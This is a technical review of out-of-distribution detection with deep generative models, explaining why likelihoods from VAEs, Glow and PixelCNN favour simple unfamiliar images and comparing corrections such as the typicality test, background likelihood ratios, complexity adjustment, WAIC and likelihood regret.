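# Novelty Scores from Generative Models Beyond Raw Likelihood

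## Why a generative model's likelihood fails to flag unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Most classifiers cannot do this. A network trained to sort photographs into ten classes assigns one of those ten to any image, often with high confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the premise behind such classifiers, that test data follow the same distribution as training data, the closed-set assumption. A system that recognises an unfamiliar input can decline to answer or pass the input to a human expert. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) want this safeguard for fields such as healthcare. For example, a classifier that identifies bacteria from short DNA sequences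 can name only the classes it has learned, but *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 60% to 80% of sequences belong to bacteria still unknown.

A novelty detector gives each input a score, and a higher score means the input is more likely to be unfamiliar. For images, low likelihood under a generative model is a very poor sign of unfamiliarity, even though the model learns the distribution of the training data, without labels, and should therefore give unfamiliar inputs a low likelihood. Researchers have built other novelty scores from the same trained models. Likelihood regret refits part of the model to each input. Other scores measure the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, or check whether several summary statistics take usual values together.

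### Three kinds of model and their likelihoods

A generative model with parameters $\theta$ defines a probability density $p_\theta(x)$ over inputs $x$, and training raises the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ over the training set. Model families differ in how they obtain $\log p_\theta(x)$.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that a hidden vector $z$, with a simple prior distribution $p(z)$, lies behind every input. A decoder network turns $z$ into a distribution over inputs, $p_\theta(x|z)$. The likelihood of $x$ is then an integral over all possible $z$, which nobody can compute directly in high dimensions. An encoder network supplies a way round: for each input it outputs a distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ over the hidden vectors that could plausibly have produced it, and training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) on the log-likelihood:

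$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}[\log p_\theta(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)]$$

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the input from the encoder's hidden vectors. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, charges for every departure of the encoder's distribution from the prior. When researchers want a closer estimate for a test input, they draw $K$ hidden vectors from the encoder and use the importance-weighted bound:

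$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_\theta(x|z^k)\,p(z^k)}{q_\phi(z^k|x)}\right]$$

With $K=1$ this is the ELBO again, and the bound tightens as $K$ grows.

A normalising flow avoids the integral. It is an invertible network $f$ that maps each input to a latent vector of the same size, usually with a standard Gaussian as the latent distribution, and its log-likelihood is exact:

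$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log-probability of the latent vector. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Glow, a 2018 flow for images, uses coupling layers to make the determinant easy to compute. Each layer copies half of the coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half, so its contribution to the volume term is the sum of the log-scales.

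An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from those before it in a fixed order and multiplies the probabilities. Its log-likelihood is also exact, $\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$.

Raw log-likelihoods grow with the size of the image, so researchers report them as bits per dimension, $-\log p_\theta(x) / (d \log 2)$ for an input with $d$ dimensions. Lower values mean higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so a difference of one bit per dimension is a difference of 3,072 bits for the whole image.

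Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well a novelty score separates two datasets. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. A value of 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower novelty scores than familiar ones. In a test such as "CIFAR-10 against SVHN", researchers train the model on the first dataset and check whether the score flags inputs from the second. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and SVHN contains images of house numbers from Google Street View.

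### The low-likelihood rule and its failure

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the training data and flagging any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) reports that his model, trained on four classes of 16-dimensional feature vectors, detected inputs from a fifth class. The paper adds that this success may have been a coincidence or may have depended on the low dimension.

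*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) applied the rule to modern image models. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.389 on SVHN, which means it assigned SVHN higher likelihood. The whole SVHN likelihood distribution was shifted upwards, so a few outliers could not account for the averages. VAEs and PixelCNNs behaved the same way. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reported the same result at about the same time.

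*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) repeated the measurement for all three kinds of model and added two artificial datasets, constant images and random noise. It also ran the test with Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, as the familiar data and the handwritten digits of MNIST as the unfamiliar data. The figures are average bits per dimension.

| Training data | Test data | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
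|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant images | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant images | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 8.89 | 8.96 | 7.71 |

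Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, by 1.40 bits per dimension or about 4,300 bits per image. Xiao and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.161 for a VAE's likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.165 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Ren and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.089 for PixelCNN++ on the same two tests.

Flagging high likelihoods instead would not help in general, because noise gets a far lower likelihood than real images in every column of the table and would pass as familiar. The failure also occurs in only one direction. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, and Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.980 for the plain likelihood on SVHN against CIFAR-10. The low-likelihood rule works when the unfamiliar images are more complex than the training images and fails when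 they are simpler.

Specialists in 2026 still regard the failure as real. Bomatter and colleagues describe the experiments behind it as "widely replicated", and reproduced it on a continuous normalising flow, a newer type of flow that carries data to noise along a learned velocity field. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, hardly better than the models of 2018. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) argue in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* that the anomaly between datasets is one case of a general preference for simple images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test set by estimated density under several models and compared the rankings with how well each image compresses as a JPEG. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model. They then retrained Glow on only the training image to which the original model had given the lowest density, and the new ranking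 of the test set still correlated between 0.84 and 0.89 with the old one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models have merely absorbed many simple training images. The preference has exceptions, though. In the table, the VAE and the PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST both gave constant images lower likelihoods than clothing.

The likelihood fails less severely outside images. Ren and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.626 for a model of bacterial DNA, which is poor but better than chance. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a flow with a plain likelihood threshold on 47 tabular datasets. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.858, the best of the 14 detectors they compared. Their criterion for failure is lenient, because they count a result as a failure of the likelihood only if most other detectors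 clearly beat it. On one dataset the flow's AUROC fell below 0.5, but they did not count this as a failure because most of the other detectors also fell below 0.5. Even so, the likelihood is a sound novelty score for much low-dimensional data like these tables, most of which have fewer than 100 columns.

### A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions

Dimension matters because high density and high probability come apart as it grows. Take a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, with mean zero and unit variance in every direction. Its log-density at a point $x$ is

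$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{\|x\|^2}{2}$$

A standard Gaussian has its highest density at the origin. For $d = 1{,}000$, the log-density there is about −919 nats (a nat is the unit of information under natural logarithms). A random draw has an average squared length $\|x\|^2$ of 1,000, since each coordinate contributes 1 on average, so its log-density averages −919 − 500 = −1,419 nats. The log-density at the origin is 500 nats above this average, which is a factor of $e^{500}$ in density.

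Samples from a 1000-dimensional standard Gaussian almost never land near the origin, even though the density is highest there. The probability of a thin shell is roughly its density times its volume, and the volume of a shell at radius $r$ grows as $r^{999}$. Because the density falls with radius, the product peaks sharply at about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$, and nearly all samples lie in a narrow shell there. The chance that a sample falls within half that radius is about $10^{-140}$. A detector that flags low likelihood would still rate the origin as the most familiar input possible.

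The same calculation shows why Bishop's rule could work on 16 features. The log-density at the origin is $d/2$ nats above the average for draws from the model, and the draws' log-density has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$. In 16 dimensions the origin is 8 nats, or 2.8 standard deviations, above the mean, and roughly one draw in 900 falls within half the typical radius. In 1,000 dimensions the origin is 22 standard deviations above the mean.

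Researchers disagree about how far the Gaussian explains the behaviour of trained networks. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that SVHN sits in a region of high density and negligible probability, like the origin, because a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers. Their own 2018 measurements complicate this, because Glow's latent vectors for SVHN had slightly lower log-probabilities than those for CIFAR-10, and SVHN's higher likelihood came from the volume term. A Glow with a constant volume term also failed, which they attributed to the location and variance of the datasets and the curvature of the model's density. Others attribute the failure to what the networks learn. Ren and colleagues point to background pixels, and Kim and colleagues list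 further explanations, including over-reliance on correlations between neighbouring pixels and plain estimation error. Whichever explanation is right, a 2021 result by Le Lan and Dinh shows that a likelihood threshold can fail even with a perfect model if the data's representation changes. Better training should fix the problem if estimation error is the cause, but not if the typicality or representation account is correct.

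### The early corrections, now baselines

Four corrections from 2018 and 2019 try to repair the likelihood. They are history by now, but later methods still measure themselves against them.

The typicality test is motivated by the Gaussian shell. It assumes that familiar inputs have log-likelihoods near the training average, and it flags an input whose log-likelihood is far from that average in either direction. For one input the novelty score is $|-\log p_\theta(x) - \hat{H}|$, where $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training set, an estimate of the model's entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues designed the test for batches. They average the negative log-likelihood over the batch before taking the difference, and they set the threshold at a high quantile of the scores of many same-sized batches resampled from held-out training data. Morningstar and colleagues note that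 performance drops noticeably as the batch shrinks to a single input, which is the case that matters most in deployment. The test also cannot detect unfamiliar data that have the same usual log-likelihoods as the training data.

Ren and colleagues instead divide the likelihood by that of a background model. They assume that an input has a background part, with statistics common to many kinds of data, and a semantic part specific to the training data. They train a second model of the same architecture on copies of the training inputs in which typically 10% to 20% of the positions are replaced at random. This corruption destroys the semantic content but leaves the background statistics. The difference $\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$ between the main model and the background model then cancels the background part, and a small value marks an unfamiliar input. On PixelCNN++ this raised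 the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For the DNA model it rose from 0.626 to 0.755. The method also requires a corruption rate, which Ren and colleagues chose using other unfamiliar data, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, although they report that simulated data also works.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà et al., 2019) adjusts for the link between likelihood and simplicity by subtracting the bits per dimension of a lossless compressor, such as PNG, from the model's. An input therefore counts as unfamiliar when the model encodes it poorly compared with the compressor. The method needs no second network, but it needs a compressor suited to the data. When Lu and colleagues applied a JPEG version of the adjustment to Glow, the corrected ranking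 of CIFAR-10 images still correlated 0.96 with JPEG complexity. The correction can change how the score separates two datasets while barely reducing the preference for simple images within one of them.

The last of the four is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which Choi and colleagues compute over an ensemble of five models trained independently on the same data:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

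A low WAIC marks an unfamiliar input. The variance term lowers the score of inputs on which the five models disagree, as they might on data unlike anything in training. Choi and colleagues said they could not fully explain their good results. On samples from a plain Gaussian, WAIC falls steadily with distance from the origin, as the likelihood does, so it should not detect an input that is too close to the origin. Yet with Glow it flagged SVHN as unfamiliar. Later groups found weaker results. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.221 for WAIC on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and Bomatter and colleagues found that the variances of familiar and unfamiliar inputs largely overlapped.

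Bomatter and colleagues also ran the fullest recent comparison, which tested three of the corrections on single images with one type of continuous flow. The entries are AUROCs.

| Test | Raw likelihood | Typicality test | Compression adjustment | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.450 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.745 |
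| SVHN against CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.736 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.609 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.449 |

CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits, here reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Every correction helps on the well-known first pair but hurts on at least one other. The typicality test is the most consistent, though it falls below chance on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the two sets of likelihoods overlap. The compression adjustment does worse than the raw likelihood on both tests that start from CelebA. Bomatter and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran the corrections on a kind of flow that the inventors had not used, so the absolute values deserve some caution, but the unevenness across pairs is harder to dismiss.

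The ratio and the compression adjustment had successes on Glow and PixelCNN, which assign very different likelihoods to familiar and unfamiliar images. Xiao and colleagues found both corrections much less effective on VAEs, and they attribute this partly to a smaller likelihood gap. A VAE separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN by 0.49 bits per dimension, about a third of Glow's gap. They suspect the gap is smaller because the VAE's narrow hidden vector forces it to discard some of the detail that Glow and PixelCNN must predict pixel by pixel.

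## Likelihood regret: refitting a VAE to each input

Xiao and colleagues built a novelty score on the VAE's encoder, a component that flows and autoregressive models lack. They take a trained VAE, refit its encoder to each input separately and measure how much the likelihood bound rises. They call this rise likelihood regret, after regret in online learning, which compares a learner's choices with the best choice in hindsight. A large rise marks the input as unfamiliar. If the rise is small, the trained encoder was already close to the best available for that input, as one would expect for inputs like the training data.

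### The formula and the algorithm

For each input the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the latent vector $z$. Write $\tau$ for that pair, $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\tau)$ for the ELBO it gives, and $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$ for the trained decoder and encoder parameters. With the decoder fixed, the best pair for one input is

$$\hat\tau(x) = \arg\max_\tau \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\tau)$$

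and likelihood regret is the difference between the bound at this optimum and the bound with the encoder as trained:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\hat\tau(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*)$$

The decoder stays fixed because a generative model can easily overfit a single image and reach a very high likelihood on it, whether or not the image resembles the training data. The encoder has much less freedom because, in these experiments, it passes the decoder only a latent vector of 100 numbers, while a colour image has 3,072 values.

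The computation for one input $x$ runs as follows.

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of $x$ with the importance-weighted bound, using $K$ latent samples from the trained encoder.
2. Hold the decoder fixed and maximise the ELBO on $x$ alone with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size of each parameter. One version updates all the encoder's weights for 100 steps. The other leaves the weights alone and updates only the mean and variance for 300 steps, starting from the encoder's output. Both use a learning rate of $10^{-4}$.
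3. Estimate the log-likelihood of $x$ again, now with $K$ samples from the refitted latent distribution.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second.

Each refit starts again from the trained encoder. The method needs no unfamiliar data or second network, but refitting adds some running time for every input.

### What the subtraction measures

The ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by an exact amount. Let $p_\theta(z|x)$ be the true posterior, meaning the distribution over latent vectors that the decoder and the prior imply for $x$ by Bayes' rule. For any latent distribution $q$,

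$$\log p_\theta(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\theta,q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)]$$

Write this once for the trained encoder's distribution $q$ and once for the refitted distribution $\hat q$. The left-hand side is the same both times, so it cancels in the subtraction:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\hat q\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)]$$

Regret is therefore the part of the encoder's error that refitting removes. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) had already named this quantity in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. They call the difference between the log-likelihood and the ELBO the inference gap and split it in two. The approximation gap remains even with the best distribution of the chosen type, because a simple Gaussian cannot match every posterior. The amortisation gap is the rest, and it arises because one encoder network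 is used for all inputs instead of a separate optimisation for each. With a complete refit, likelihood regret is the amortisation gap of a single input.

Suppose two inputs both have an exact log-likelihood of −1,400 nats. For the first, the trained encoder's distribution diverges from the true posterior by 5 nats and refitting reduces this to 3, so the ELBO rises from −1,405 to −1,403 and the regret is 2. For the second, refitting reduces the divergence from 60 nats to 10, so the ELBO rises from −1,460 to −1,410 and the regret is 50. A regret threshold between 2 and 50 separates the inputs even though their likelihoods are identical.

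The cancellation also explains how regret can succeed where the likelihood fails. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 assigns SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 by 0.49 bits per dimension, or about 1,040 nats per image. This advantage cancels in the difference, apart from the small contribution of the encoder's error.

Xiao and colleagues also interpret regret as the log ratio of two likelihoods, one from the VAE with the best latent distribution for the input and one from the VAE as trained. But the likelihood $p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x|z)p(z)\,dz$ depends on the decoder and the prior, not the encoder, so both VAEs assign $x$ the same likelihood and the log ratio is zero. Regret exists only because the ELBO is an imperfect estimate of the log-likelihood. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers, complaining about notation, also noted that $p(x)$ in theory does not depend on the encoder.

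Later work still interprets likelihood regret as a likelihood ratio. Bomatter and colleagues describe the method as fine-tuning the generative model on the test sample and taking the log ratio of the two likelihoods, and Salehi and colleagues refer to an "ideal model" for each sample. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, are more exact. They compare the method with the classical likelihood ratio test, which refits the parameters of the density itself, and point out that Xiao's group refitted only the encoder.

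The published formula also differs from the published algorithm. The formula subtracts two ELBOs. The algorithm maximises the ELBO during the refit but computes the regret from the importance-weighted bound, which approaches $\log p_\theta(x)$ as the number of samples $K$ grows, whichever encoder supplies them. With enough samples, the regret would therefore shrink to zero. In practice $K$ is never large enough for badly encoded inputs, because the number of samples required grows roughly exponentially with the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. A mismatch of 50 nats requires on the order of $e^{50}$ samples, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The computed regret is thus the part of the amortisation gap that remains with $K$ samples, so values computed with different $K$ are not comparable. The regret can even be negative, since a rise in the ELBO does not guarantee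 a rise in the importance-weighted bound.

The refit is also short. Adam rarely moves a parameter by more than about the learning rate in one step, so 300 steps at $10^{-4}$ shift each latent mean by at most about 0.03, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1. Cremer and colleagues, who needed the true optimum, used a learning rate ten times higher and stopped only when the average bound had failed to improve over ten successive checks, 100 steps apart. When only the mean and variance are refitted, the score therefore mostly reflects how steeply the bound rises near the encoder's output, and it may miss some of the improvement available at the optimum. Refitting the encoder's weights can move the latent mean further, because many thousands of weights change at once.

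### Why the gap should be larger for unfamiliar inputs

Xiao and colleagues justify the method by the intuition that a model has seen nothing like an unfamiliar input, so its trained configuration is unlikely to be near the best one for that input. According to the paper's meta-review, they gave no analysis of why the method might work or when it might not. Research on amortised inference provides some of that analysis.

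Training adjusts the encoder only on training inputs, so its output on other inputs is unconstrained. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that a single fitted encoder will not generalise to unfamiliar inputs and will give "confidently wrong" posteriors. The decoder contributes too. Cremer and colleagues found that it adapts to the type of latent distribution used in training. On MNIST, a VAE trained with simple Gaussians reached a bound of −91.23 nats when they fitted the best simple Gaussian to each image. A VAE trained with a more flexible type of distribution reached only −113.54 under the same procedure, although the two models had nearly the same log-likelihood. Training thus shapes the true posteriors of the training images into forms that the encoder can match, but it puts no such pressure on the posteriors of unfamiliar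 images.

Familiar inputs also have an amortisation gap, and its size depends on the data. Cremer and colleagues trained a separate VAE on each of three datasets and measured the gaps on training images. The amortisation gap was 1.34 nats on MNIST, 4.22 on Fashion-MNIST and 37.47 on a version of CIFAR-10 with coarser colours, where it made up about 70% of the inference gap. Richer images are harder to encode, so a complicated familiar photograph could have a larger regret than a simple unfamiliar picture. The encoder may do even worse on held-out data. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) defines the amortised inference generalisation gap as the average difference between the optimal and the amortised ELBO on test data from the training distribution. This is the average regret of a familiar test input, so an unfamiliar input needs a larger regret to stand out.

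VAEs reconstruct unfamiliar images surprisingly well, and Xiao and colleagues found no obvious differences between reconstructions before and after the refit, except on some MNIST digits. Likelihood regret detects errors in the latent distribution that reconstruction quality does not reveal.

### Results on images

The main experiments use two VAEs, one trained on Fashion-MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and 5,000 random images from each dataset. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes. The table entries are AUROCs. The last two columns give results for the PNG complexity adjustment and the background-model ratio on the same VAEs.

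| Test | Raw likelihood | Regret, encoder refit | Regret, mean and variance refit | PNG adjustment | Background ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.924 |
| Fashion-MNIST against KMNIST | 0.731 | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.708 | 0.983 |
| Fashion-MNIST against NotMNIST | 0.943 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST against CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.907 | 0.968 |
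| Fashion-MNIST against SVHN | 0.999 | 1 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.785 |
| Fashion-MNIST against noise | 1 | 1 | 0.963 | 0.453 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST against constant images | 0.928 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.775 |
| CIFAR-10 against MNIST | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.792 |
| CIFAR-10 against Fashion-MNIST | 0.074 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.992 | 0.807 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.843 | 0.912 | 0.265 |
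| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.640 | 0.624 | 0.632 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
| CIFAR-10 against noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.922 | 0.032 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 against constant images | 0.258 | 0.974 | 0.924 | 1 | 0.470 |

Likelihood regret corrects the two best-known failures of raw likelihood, raising the AUROC from 0.201 to 0.988 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and from 0.193 to 0.875 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It also keeps the likelihood's near-perfect detection of noise. The PNG adjustment beats it on SVHN, but regret with the encoder refit never scores below 0.691, while both rival scores fall below 0.3 on at least one comparison.

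The paper's ROC curves for the same two tests give slightly different numbers, 0.165 to 0.999 for MNIST and 0.161 to 0.876 for SVHN. The curves come from an initial demonstration on 1,000 random images per dataset, while the table uses 5,000. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because an AUROC near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.01 with 1,000 images of each kind, and the likelihood figures from the curves and the table differ by more than 0.03. A separate training run or some other change in set-up may account for the rest. The table is the better guide because it uses more images.

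Regret improves on likelihood for the harder dataset pairs but still doesn't give a usable detector. Xiao and colleagues attribute the weak results on LSUN and CelebA to the similarity of their textures to those in CIFAR-10. A threshold that catches 80% of SVHN images also flags 18% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, and catching 80% of CelebA or LSUN images raises the false alarms to 37% and 46%. A reviewer objected that even the AUROC of 0.87 on SVHN is not close to the optimum, since about one in eight pairs of an SVHN and a CIFAR-10 image is still ranked in the wrong order.

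Xiao and colleagues also tested regret on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in a hundred other classes, using a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. Regret reached an AUROC of only 0.582, against 0.489 for the raw likelihood. Handwritten letters from EMNIST were much easier to detect with a VAE trained on MNIST, at 0.963 against 0.781. In one of the few tests of regret outside images, they trained a VAE on the bacterial DNA of Ren and colleagues. Regret reached 0.745 and the likelihood 0.538. Regret's score was slightly below the 0.755 that Ren's group obtained with the background ratio on an autoregressive model.

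Refitting the whole encoder does better than refitting only the mean and variance in ten of the table's fourteen rows, and in the other four the two are level or differ by 0.001. Xiao and colleagues suggest that refitting the encoder is more constrained, which keeps the latent variables of familiar inputs from moving too far. The step sizes are evidence against this, because they barely let the latent means move when only the mean and variance are refitted. It is at least as plausible that refitting the encoder does better because it moves the latent variables of unfamiliar inputs further.

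### Why the older corrections transfer badly to VAEs

The background ratio scored 0.930 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with PixelCNN++ but 0.265 with a VAE. For the VAE test, Xiao and colleagues trained background models with 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels corrupted and kept the best. They attribute the low score to the VAE's latent vector, which smooths out background detail in both the main and background models. The ratio depends on how much better the main model predicts individual pixels than the background model does, so little contrast remains.

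The complexity adjustment works only if the model's likelihoods differ between datasets by more than the compressed file lengths do. Noise is almost incompressible, so the adjustment subtracts a large number from the model's code length. Noise still looks unfamiliar under Glow and PixelCNN because they use 5.33 and 6.60 more bits per dimension to encode it than to encode CIFAR-10 images. The VAE uses only 1.86 more, which is less than the difference in compressed length, so the AUROC falls to 0.032.

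The noise row, however, is weaker evidence against the adjustment than it looks. No model can encode independent, uniform draws from 256 levels in fewer than 8 bits each on average, so the VAE's average of 5.98 bits per dimension on noise is impossible if every colour channel of every pixel has its own random value. The noise images may repeat one value across the three channels, or the estimate may contain an error.

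Other failures do not depend on noise. With JPEG2000 in place of PNG as the compressor, the adjustment scored 0.553 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.315 on CIFAR-10 against LSUN. The method itself is partly responsible, because Xiao and colleagues also measured 0.633 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST with the PNG adjustment on Glow. The adjustment had done well on that kind of model when the two datasets were swapped.

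They also tested a fourth competing score, the latent Mahalanobis distance, which adds the reconstruction error to the distance between an input's latent vector and the training set's average latent vector. It did well with the Fashion-MNIST model but scored 0.279 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.027 on CIFAR-10 against MNIST.

### Refitting the decoder

Xiao and colleagues claim that regret works because the refit changes only the latent distribution. To test this, they refitted the decoder alone, and then the encoder and decoder together. The AUROCs on the CIFAR-10 VAE were as follows.

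| Unfamiliar data | Raw likelihood | Encoder refit | Decoder refit | Whole VAE refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.212 | 0.195 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.526 | 0.468 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.655 | 0.488 |
| Constant images | 0.258 | 0.974 | 0.435 | 0.322 |
| Noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0 | 0.002 |

On the Fashion-MNIST VAE, refitting the whole model gave an AUROC of 0.124 against MNIST. Xiao and colleagues explain that a decoder that is free to change can overfit any image, familiar or not. This would account for an AUROC near 0.5, but many of the values are far below that, and most are close to the raw likelihood's. The resemblance makes sense if the refit lifts every image to nearly the same high likelihood, because regret is then the negative log-likelihood plus a constant and ranks images just as the raw likelihood does. Noise is an exception, since the raw likelihood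 detects it perfectly and the whole-model refit almost never does. Random pixels are hard to memorise, so a short refit probably raises their likelihood less than it raises that of a photograph.

Refitting the decoder changes the density, so it is the closer of the two versions to a true likelihood ratio, but it fails on a VAE. Bergamin and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to compute two other classical test statistics by refitting all the parameters of their generative models to new data with a few gradient steps. They gave up because the updates were very unstable.

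A true likelihood ratio can work when the refit is narrow enough. In their response to the reviewers, Xiao and colleagues applied regret to Glow and PixelCNN, refitting only Glow's last coupling block and PixelCNN's last convolutional layer. Both models have exact likelihoods, so the rise after refitting is a true change in density, unaffected by encoder error. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10 against SVHN were 0.894 for Glow and 0.889 for PixelCNN, slightly higher than for the VAE. On CelebA they were 0.735 and 0.774. One reviewer welcomed these experiments but found them rushed, and noted that alternatives such as optimising the latent code directly remained untested. The ablations also don't include the matching experiment for a VAE, which would refit only the decoder's last layer. Without it, the failure of the decoder refit may be due as much to the number of free parameters as to the choice of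 the decoder.

### The KL weight and the size of the network

Many VAEs multiply the KL term of the ELBO by a coefficient β. Values below 1 tend to give better samples, and values above 1 encourage each latent variable to capture a separate factor. Regret is not sensitive to β. With β at 0.1, 0.5, 5 and 10, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.835 and 0.873 against SVHN and between 0.706 and 0.718 against CelebA. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST it varied a little more, from 0.948 to 0.997.

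Network size matters more. Xiao and colleagues varied the number of channels in every convolutional layer from a quarter of the original to four times as many. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the smaller networks had AUROCs of 0.868 and 0.875, about the same as the standard one. Doubling the channels lowered the AUROC to 0.814, and quadrupling them lowered it to 0.790. Xiao and colleagues describe the method as robust to capacity, which is fair for the Fashion-MNIST models. On SVHN, however, the largest network loses a little under a quarter of the standard network's margin over chance and misranks about one pair in five. On CelebA, the AUROC rose instead, to 0.793 with double the channels and 0.753 with quadruple.

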